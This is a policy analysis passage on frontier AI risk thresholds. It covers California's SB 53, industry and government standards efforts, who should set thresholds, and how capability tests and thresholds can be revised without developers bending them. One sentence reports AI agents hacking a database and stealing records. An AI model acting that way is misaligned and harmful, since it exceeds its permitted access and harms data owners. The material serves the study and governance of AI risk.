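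### How California defines catastrophe

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from one of several listed causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

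This definition sets the severity of the harm but not its probability. A developer has to consider an attack that could kill 51 people, but the law does not establish whether a one in a hundred or a one in a million chance of such an attack is acceptable. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that accumulates over many incidents. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion without meeting the definition.

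A large developer sets its own thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. It must describe them in a published safety framework, along with the safeguards it applies and its use of outside evaluators. The developer must then follow that framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, defines harm the same way as California's and imposes similar framework duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. AEI sees mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

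### Why a weak framework is easier to obey

California enforces whatever a company has written, so a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that each complete The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, in six of ten runs, and both release them to the public without an outside review.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
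| Published threshold | More than one complete run in ten | "Significant" cyber risk, in the judgement of its safety team |
| Published response | No release until outside experts approve the safeguards | The company will consider appropriate safeguards |
| Test result | Six complete runs in ten | Six complete runs in ten |
| Release without outside review | Violates its framework | Probably complies |

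The public faces the same danger from both models, but only Developer A has clearly broken the law. Developer A could have avoided breaking it by adopting Developer B's wording before the release. It would have had to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but the law doesn't require the reasons to be good.

The law limits how little a company can promise. The framework has to cover every subject the law lists, and the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Publication also lets customers, investors and journalists compare frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares those of twelve companies and includes the related guidance from SB 53 and the EU Code. A company whose framework was much vaguer than the others would at least stand out.

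These pressures are real but probably weak. Even the best policy in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored only 35%, so a company could write a vague policy and still resemble its competitors. California's penalty for breaking a strict promise is also small, so a company that wrote a strict framework there would be risking its reputation more than its money. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, compared with $600 million in the EU for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue.

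The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the federal government hold every published framework to minimum standards that define what is adequate, with independent assessors checking that companies meet them. Developer B's framework might then fail before the company released anything. But someone in the federal government would have to write those standards, and would face the same difficulties with numbers as the companies do.

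### Trusting and verifying

SB 53 also has no regular procedure for checking whether a company has kept its promises. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the example, no one could establish a violation until an outsider learned that Developer A's model had completed six runs.

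*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study published in November 2026, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as a way to learn more about AI risks before legislating further. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain power to check those disclosures. The main choices the study identifies as still open to California include how detailed company frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how to sort through incident reports.

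The study finds that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It calls the law a "critical first step" and predicts that others will follow. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, which is subject to the law, but the study's findings on verification support closer scrutiny of companies.

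A severity threshold that is sensible for defining a catastrophe can be much too high for deciding which warning signs developers should report to the state. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack by OpenAI's agents, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that broke into a database and stole records would not meet this condition, even if the same ability could do far more damage elsewhere.

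California has started building a system of outside checks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one new law that creates government-approved auditors and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to get an audit. A developer that chooses to get one may cite it if it is later sued over harm from its model, though the audit won't settle the case. The state must publish its criteria for approving auditors by May 2027.

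Moses adds that no California law sets a substantive standard a model must meet before release. An auditor could therefore confirm that Developer B had followed its framework but could not fail the model for being dangerous. The governor's November recommendations for baseline standards and independent testing would address this, but they need legislation.

### A standards body run by the industry

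Some of the companies that would have to meet such standards want to write them together. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

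Unlike FINRA, the planned body would have no government oversight under the current plan, and nobody has specified what it could do to a company that broke its rules. FINRA is private, but US law requires most brokerage firms to join it, and it can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. Stan reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order that would have provided it did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

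If membership is voluntary, the body can't maintain a threshold so strict that its members would rather leave than accept it. Suppose it required a pause for any model that completed The Last Ones in half of its runs. A company whose new model did so could resign, which would give its rivals a reason to resign too. The members might prefer to agree on how to run the test and let each company set its own threshold. Their results would then be comparable, but no company would be bound to act on them.

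Even good testing may achieve little by itself. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Bogen's list includes measurement standards, ways to tell affected people about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems that testers find. The Standards Authority would cover measurement standards and perhaps some of the notification. A duty to fix problems would depend on powers that its founders have left undecided.

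### The White House accord

The US government has meanwhile sought promises directly from the companies. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, described negotiations in July that built on a June executive order. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

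According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against.

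Internal controls are a company's own rules and checks, such as who must approve a release and who may overrule the safety team. A minimum standard for them could require every company to have a written threshold and to record each decision about it, which would make it harder for executives to ignore a bad test result. But unless the January standards also include threshold values for dangerous capabilities, two companies could both have excellent controls and still release models with very different levels of risk. Because the accord is voluntary, it is unclear what would happen to a company whose auditor found a serious failure.

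### Britain's work on best practice

Britain has much of the expertise needed to write technical standards but no law that would make companies follow them. In October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need. The paper warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and that several established safety practices have fallen behind. AISI hopes its work with developers will lead to best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

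AISI also belongs to a network of public institutes whose ten members include Japan, the US and the EU. In July, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first joint guidance on evaluation. Shared methods could remove some of the differences in prompts and computing budgets that make scores hard to compare, but they would not establish which score is acceptable.

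The institute's influence depends on companies' willingness to cooperate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but points out that it has no legal power to demand access. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed the company to accepting outside evaluators within its teams.

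More voluntary promises followed in December. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which commit them to a "human-centred approach". The principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to go further. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee praises AISI's research but stresses that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It concludes that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide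 how much risk society should accept. For now, AISI can advise a company on how to measure a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, but no British authority is legally responsible for deciding what level of ability is unacceptable.

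## Who should set the threshold, companies or regulators?

In Britain, companies decide how dangerous their own models may be, partly because no public authority has that job. Setting a threshold involves deciding how much harm is tolerable, what value on a metric corresponds to that much harm, and whether a particular system has crossed that value. People who argue about whether a regulator should take on the job often treat these three decisions as one.

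US nuclear regulation keeps these decisions apart. In the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. This was a judgement about tolerable harm, and Koessler and colleagues cite the Commission's work as an example of public consultation on a risk threshold. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was:

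0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million a year

Nobody can measure such a small risk directly, so engineers translated it into a limit on how often a plant may release a large amount of radiation before its neighbours can evacuate, about once in 100,000 years of operation. An engineer who knows how often valves fail can help work out whether a given reactor meets that limit, but has no special authority on how many deaths the neighbours should accept.

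### The case for the companies

The people who trained a model usually know the most about what it can do. They have the test data, including for some models that nobody outside the company has seen, and they know which results came from a faulty test. They should therefore help choose the metric and the value for a threshold meant to separate dangerous models from safe ones.

Companies have limited knowledge of the harm their models could do, because that harm also depends on the world outside the company. If a model can break into small networks, an intelligence agency may have a better idea than the company of who would use it, and a hospital knows better how a week without computers would harm its patients. Neither kind of knowledge determines how much of that harm is tolerable.

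Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic published at least four versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while a European standard takes six years on average. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warned that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years Congress can take to act. But a company can loosen a threshold as quickly as it can correct one. Speed also matters much more for some decisions than others. The test score that corresponds to a given danger may change every few months, but the number of deaths people will tolerate probably doesn't change that often.

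Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues that a careful company can raise standards without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, he says, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account, and he concedes that competition can also lower standards. The low scores of companies' safety frameworks suggest that good practice has not spread far. A company may also copy a practice that is easy to adopt to attract staff, but refuse to copy a threshold that would delay its next model.

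### Why companies' incentives are a problem

Suppose that releasing a model now would earn a company $2 billion but have a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the release is an expected net loss for society even if the company's entire profit counts as a benefit. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion and it still expects to gain from releasing the model.

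Companies consider more than profit. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay probably hurt the company somewhat, but it was voluntary, and another company could have gone ahead in the same situation.

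Rivals make the problem worse, because the public is exposed to the least careful developer. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41%

Amodei similarly argues that a single company's "defection" would be enough to endanger the public, even if the others operate safely. He concludes that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution.

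A company also can't get the consent of everyone its model might harm. Its customers have agreed to its terms, but a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack has not. When a company sets its own threshold, it therefore decides how much risk other people will bear.

### The case for regulators

Regulators arguably have more legitimacy than companies because whoever exposes people to a risk should answer to those people, and voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. A regulator can also enforce the same limit on every company, so that a careful developer doesn't lose customers to a careless one. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single British AI regulator with the power to enforce its rules (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

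All three advantages weaken when a model is developed in one country and affects people in another. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that US and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. If the US government set a threshold, it would in practice decide the risk for many people who can't vote in American elections. That is still better than leaving the decision to companies, since at least some of those affected would have a say, but it falls far short of consent from everyone affected.

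Governments can also be slow to decide what they want. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a British government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. But a legislature can give a regulator the power to set and change thresholds, as aviation law does, rather than settle every one itself.

A regulator may still depend on companies for its evidence. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Legal powers to demand documents would help, and so would testimony from former employees. Byrne's committee opened its inquiry into AI security risks in October by hearing from people who had left OpenAI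 and Anthropic over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*). But the regulator would also need staff who could understand the data, and AI companies compete for the same people.

Another worry is that regulators will come to serve the industry they oversee. A House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of such regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the chair of another parliamentary committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this a "clear conflict of interest". Because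 ARIA doesn't set AI rules, the case is evidence of close ties rather than regulatory capture.

Regulatory capture gives companies some influence over the threshold, but setting it themselves would give them complete control, so capture is a poor argument for leaving the threshold to them. Capture could still do harm, because customers and courts may trust a weak threshold more if a regulator has approved it.

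The risk that an early number becomes permanent is harder to address. The EU's compute threshold has not changed since legislators agreed on it in 2023, and the four-fifths rule dates from 1978. Companies plan around a number, and any change creates losers who will oppose it. Koessler and colleagues say one advantage of risk thresholds is that they avoid locking in safety measures prematurely. For example, a law could keep the same limit on expected deaths while engineers changed the corresponding test score.

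### What the experts preferred

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) was the first survey on this subject. GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford published it in August 2025. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were other AI researchers. The 166 who took part, in September and October 2024, rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 for the opening statements to about 114 for the last. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

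The table gives the average ratings for who should set thresholds, from 126 to 128 answers per statement.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
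| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds was the least popular of all 98. Opposition to governments acting alone was much milder. Panels were popular, but that leaves open what happens when their members disagree. If a panel needed unanimity, each company on it would have a veto, and if it only gave advice, the government would still have to decide.

Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average rating 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). They also thought companies might downplay risks to stay within a limit (1.44). They were much less sure that thresholds should be numerical (0.62), and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed. The proposal that exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release averaged exactly zero, mainly because participants considered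 risk estimates unreliable.

Participants from the private sector gave an average score of 0.5 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. They also leaned against using compute to choose which models to examine, while the others favoured it. Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, so these differences are based on few answers.

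The survey is better evidence of what informed people feared than of which arrangement works. More than half of those invited did not take part, and the answers predate the events of 2026. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, which may have made thresholds seem desirable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The conflicts of interest that participants feared have a well-documented precedent in aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from a faulty sensor.

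The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for certifying the aircraft. It had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf, but kept the decision about how much risk was tolerable. Its guidance applied the once-in-a-billion limit only to catastrophic failures, and allowed a less serious "major" failure up to about once in 100,000 flight-hours.

The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. This classification allowed the failure to occur about 10,000 times as often as one classed as catastrophic. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing withheld this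 from the FAA. The company was competing with Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training.

The FAA's strict limit for catastrophic failures gave passengers little protection once the manufacturer could decide that a failure belonged in another category. An AI company has similar freedom when it decides whether its model's help to a weapon maker is "significant". The House committee also reported that in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. Evaluators employed by an AI company could face the same pressure, even if they were honest and skilled.

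The FAA also made a serious mistake. After the first crash, it estimated that the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it, but it still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. Taking all the decisions away from Boeing would not have prevented that error.

One disaster cannot show that delegating checks to manufacturers is generally unsafe. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became much safer, and checking every part itself would have required far more engineers. In 2020 Congress kept the system but tightened it. The FAA now has to review a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates checks on a critical system. An AI regulator could similarly approve the assumptions behind a test, such as the computing budget and how to count refusals, and let the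 company run it.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect. A developer can withdraw an online model in minutes, much faster than airlines can ground a fleet, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The FAA also had binding limits, accident records and the power to ground aircraft. Where AI companies set their own thresholds, the government often has no such power to delegate, so the MAX failures happened under much stronger oversight than most AI companies face.

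### Deciding how much harm is tolerable

Deciding how much harm is acceptable is the part of setting a threshold that companies have the weakest claim to, because it depends least on technical knowledge and most on whose interests count. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to make this decision. It treats the lack of a definition of acceptable harm as a separate problem from verifying safety claims and from the power to stop a model.

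The committee also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty could apply to dangers that no threshold covers, but a court or regulator would still have to decide how much prevention was enough. On 30 November, Burnham presented four principles as the start of a conversation: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. None of them includes a level of acceptable risk.

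Advocates of public participation want the people at risk to have a say in the threshold. They argue that acceptable risk is a value judgement and that experts have no special authority over values. The experts in the survey only partly agreed. They rated input from academic and research institutions at 1.43, from the people most affected at 1.04 and from the general public at 0.66, and some doubted that the public had enough technical knowledge to contribute.

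That objection applies to choosing a test score but much less to deciding what harm is tolerable. A hospital patient doesn't need to know how a model works to weigh a small chance of a cancelled operation against faster drug research. Participation can also reveal preferences that a calculation of expected harm would miss. One certain death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths have the same expected number of deaths, but many people would not consider them equally bad.

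An election is a much less precise way to find out what voters want. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy quoted by Stanton, said that voters in the 2026 midterms had signalled they were "unhappy about AI". That gives Congress a reason to act but doesn't show how much risk voters would accept. A consultation could ask about particular harms, as long as the legislature made the final choice and explained any departure from the responses.

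### Turning that decision into a value

The companies' knowledge is hard to replace here, as is outsiders' knowledge of attackers and defences. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A specific number can hide these disagreements. In evidence recorded by the UK Parliament, a minister said that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where AI was likely to go. David Sacks objected to the compute threshold in Anthropic's draft bill because he thought it would cover far too many companies.

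Leaving out the number can leave too much to the regulator's discretion. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the safety section of the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice. It argued that this gave the AI Office almost complete power to define the word, and that a cautious official could keep interrupting training for very long tests. It also warned that more definite answers could lock in the wrong rules. Both concerns are reasonable, and together they favour a number that a named body can change over a permanent number or none at all.

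In a workable division, the regulator would set the tolerable harm, and each company would propose a threshold with its evidence. The regulator would approve or reject it after consulting independent scientists. Where companies' models and tests were similar enough, the regulator could set one threshold for all of them, so that none gained by proposing a weak one. The survey offers little support for this plan. Participants were neutral about a statement on governments and companies setting thresholds together, which gave the example of governments setting outer limits and companies setting their own thresholds within them. But the survey did not ask about letting the regulator reject a company's threshold.

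### Judging whether a system has crossed it

Companies will always run their own tests because they need the results during training, so the dispute is over whose verdict counts. The experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

Amodei's principles for legislation would also move this judgement outside the company. They would require:

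- a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- testing by government agencies or by organisations they license, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control
- outside evaluators inside each company, with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices
- a "speed limit" to prevent AI from fully improving itself without human involvement
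- limits on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry

The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public were "unacceptable". Amodei wants the government to follow a well-defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. That would protect companies from the discretion that worried Inference Magazine, but the principles Stanton reports do not define "unacceptable". Like the British committee, Amodei leaves how much harm is tolerable to a later political decision. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that would hold its rivals to measures it has already begun to adopt.

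Embedded evaluators could see results that a company would leave out of a report, so a regulator would depend less on evidence the company selected. Their independence would depend on who paid them. If a company chose its own evaluator, one who failed a profitable model might lose the contract the next year. A regulator could remove that threat by assigning evaluators and paying them from a fee on all developers.

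## How can a threshold be revised without being bent to suit the developer?

Any threshold on what a model can do will need revising as models improve, whether a company or a regulator sets it. The developer usually has the best evidence that a threshold is out of date, and often the most to gain from a looser one. A good revision procedure has to use the developer's evidence without letting the developer decide the result.

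### A fixed procedure

A company can change a test result without changing the threshold, for example by giving the model a smaller computing budget. Anterola and colleagues therefore specify the test procedure as well as the threshold for their proposed cyber trigger, which is a complete run of The Last Ones on 100 million tokens. Testers would have to use a standard set-up and register the number of runs in advance. The trigger would be a common minimum for all companies, and each could set a stricter threshold for itself.

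Anterola and colleagues chose "any complete run" as the trigger, rather than a percentage, because no model released before 2026 had managed one. The first success therefore marked a real change, and nobody has to defend a particular figure. In April 2026 the trigger would have applied to both GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold of its own.

The proposal also requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but a single success always achieves that. The rule therefore requires only one success, and the chance of meeting it depends on the number of runs.

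| True success rate | Chance of crossing in 10 runs | In 30 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

Registering the number of test runs in advance keeps testers from stopping when the results suit them, but a company could still register only five runs. The rule would have to set the same number for every company.

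The interval would matter if its lower end had to exceed a positive value, such as 5%. A model would then need at least three successes in ten runs, so Mythos Preview's six would cross the threshold and GPT-5.5's first result of two would not. But a model with a true success rate of 20% would still miss the threshold about two times in three, and a developer would still benefit from running few tests. It would instead benefit from running more if it had to add safeguards unless the upper end of the interval was below 5%. To avoid adding them, it would need at least 72 runs, even if every run failed.

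A fixed procedure also goes out of date as models improve and computing gets cheaper. Anterola and colleagues plan for this with higher thresholds for finding software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets. They say AI systems have already passed the threshold for finding flaws in open-source software, where one system found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### Replacing a saturated test

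When a test saturates, a regulator can switch to a harder one, but the old threshold will not mean the same thing on the new test. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 80%. Before switching, the regulator runs both tests on the same five models.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% |
| B | 73% | 12% |
| C | 88% | 27% |
| D | 98% | 73% |
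| E | 99% | 88% |

A score of 80% on the old test lies about halfway between models B and C, so the matching value on the new test is about 19%. If the regulator had kept 80% as the threshold for the new test, model D would no longer have needed the extra safeguards, despite scoring 98% on the old test.

The link fails near the top of the old test. Models D and E differ by one question in a hundred on the old test but by 15 points on the new one. If the old threshold had been 98.5%, almost any new threshold from 73% to 88% could have matched it. The regulator therefore needs to link the tests while the old one still separates models on both sides of the threshold.

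Epoch AI uses a more formal method, item response theory, to combine several mathematics tests. It estimates an ability θ for each model, and for each question a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

If enough models have taken both tests, all the questions fit on one scale, and a regulator can state the threshold as a level of ability. With a = 1 and difficulties of 0 and 3, this formula fits the scores in the example and gives a matching value of 17% rather than 19%.

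This method also needs questions that are hard enough and models that have been scored on both tests. When Anthropic placed Mythos Preview on such a scale, most of the available tests were too easy for the model, and the company's internal data had few tests and models in common with the public data, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the analysis.

METR replaced its task set with an updated version in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then tested 14 models again (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). For five of those models, the table shows the length of task, in minutes, that each could complete half the time.

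| Model | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

o3 would have been within a two-hour limit on the old tasks and just over it on the new ones, although the model had not changed. Judging by o3 and GPT-5, the equivalent limit on the new tasks is about 175 minutes. But the estimates for the older models fell while those for the newer ones rose, so no single conversion factor works for every threshold.

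METR had estimates for 33 models on the old tasks but could not re-test some because they were no longer publicly available. A regulator who expects to replace a test therefore needs lasting access to old models. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both versions. The new software alone lowered o3's estimate from 94 to 78 minutes, though METR found that the software explained a fairly small share of the overall changes.

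A developer that ran the comparison itself could bias it, for example by testing its models carelessly on the old test and carefully on the new one. The matching value would then be too high, which would loosen the threshold. An outside body should therefore run both tests, with the same effort on each.

### Thresholds on the rate of progress

For the automation of AI research, Anterola and colleagues avoid choosing a level of ability. They derived their threshold of five times the past trend for three months from OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speed-up for "several months", and Anthropic's, which requires a doubling over a year. If "several" means three, both add the same amount of extra progress:

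- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months
- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

The two are equivalent only in this respect. If progress ran at four times the trend for three years, it would add nine extra years of progress without crossing the fivefold threshold.

Applying the threshold takes three steps: measure progress on an index that combines many tests, fit a trend to a fixed past period, and compare the newest model's rate of improvement with that trend. For Mythos Preview, they measured the gain since Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. They took the past trend from two older models released 357 days apart:

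(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

(138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year

The ratio is about 2.7, well below five. Anterola and colleagues note that a company could avoid the threshold by delaying a release. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back until day 250, the ratio would have been 1.4. Only someone with access to unreleased models could detect such a delay.

The past trend may also include some of the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, and the past trend used for Mythos Preview ends with a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the trend before reasoning models was half as steep, at 8.2 points a year, then Mythos Preview crossed the threshold with a ratio of 5.3.

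METR's time horizons support equally contradictory conclusions. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. That is just over half the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025, but longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for the trend since 2024. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a company that could choose its baseline could report either a large acceleration or none.

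The size of a gain also depends on the scale used. *General capability*, a forum post, compares such indexes to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 isn't necessarily the same as that between 115 and 130. If a model's time horizon goes from 1 hour to 10 in one year and to 100 in the next, the second year's gain is ten times the first's in hours but the same in doublings.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much these choices can change a result. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

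A company can also dispute what caused a jump. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's jump to advances by human researchers, which would not count towards the threshold under its own policy. Anterola and colleagues point out that faster progress increases other risks whatever its cause, because defences have less time to adapt. A rule that ignored the cause would be harder to evade, though it would sometimes apply to a company that had simply bought more computing power.

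### Safety margins and early warnings

A model can pass a threshold between two tests, so some companies set a lower value that gives an early warning. How much lower depends on how often they test. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the limit is 100 hours and tests take place every six months, the warning value should be:

100 ÷ 2<sup>6 ÷ 3.6</sup> = 32 hours

A company that tested every three months could set the warning value at 56 hours. If the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, a company that tested twice a year would need to lower the value to 19 hours. The warning value also needs a margin for measurement error. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the upper end of its interval was 66 hours, so the model would have triggered the 32-hour warning only if the rule used the upper end.

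Google DeepMind's framework uses "alert thresholds" to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next risk assessment. According to the framework text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company may test more often or adjust the alerts if progress makes the safety buffer too small.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities in March 2025, and that Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months. Google sped up its work on safeguards and began preparing its response. The alert worked, but Newman and colleagues object that Google alone decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. A company in that position can raise the alert threshold or answer each warning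 with more testing.

Anthropic replaced its original sixfold margin with a verbal one. Its May 2025 policy let a model keep the existing safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A biology trial soon showed how hard that distance can be to judge. Anthropic had decided in advance that a model would trigger a warning if it doubled participants' scores on laboratory protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82 times and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97 times. Because the samples were small and no intervals were published, nobody could tell whether the true effect of Opus 4.5 was below 2. If the warning level had been 1.5, Opus 4 would have triggered it six months earlier.

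### Review dates and expiry

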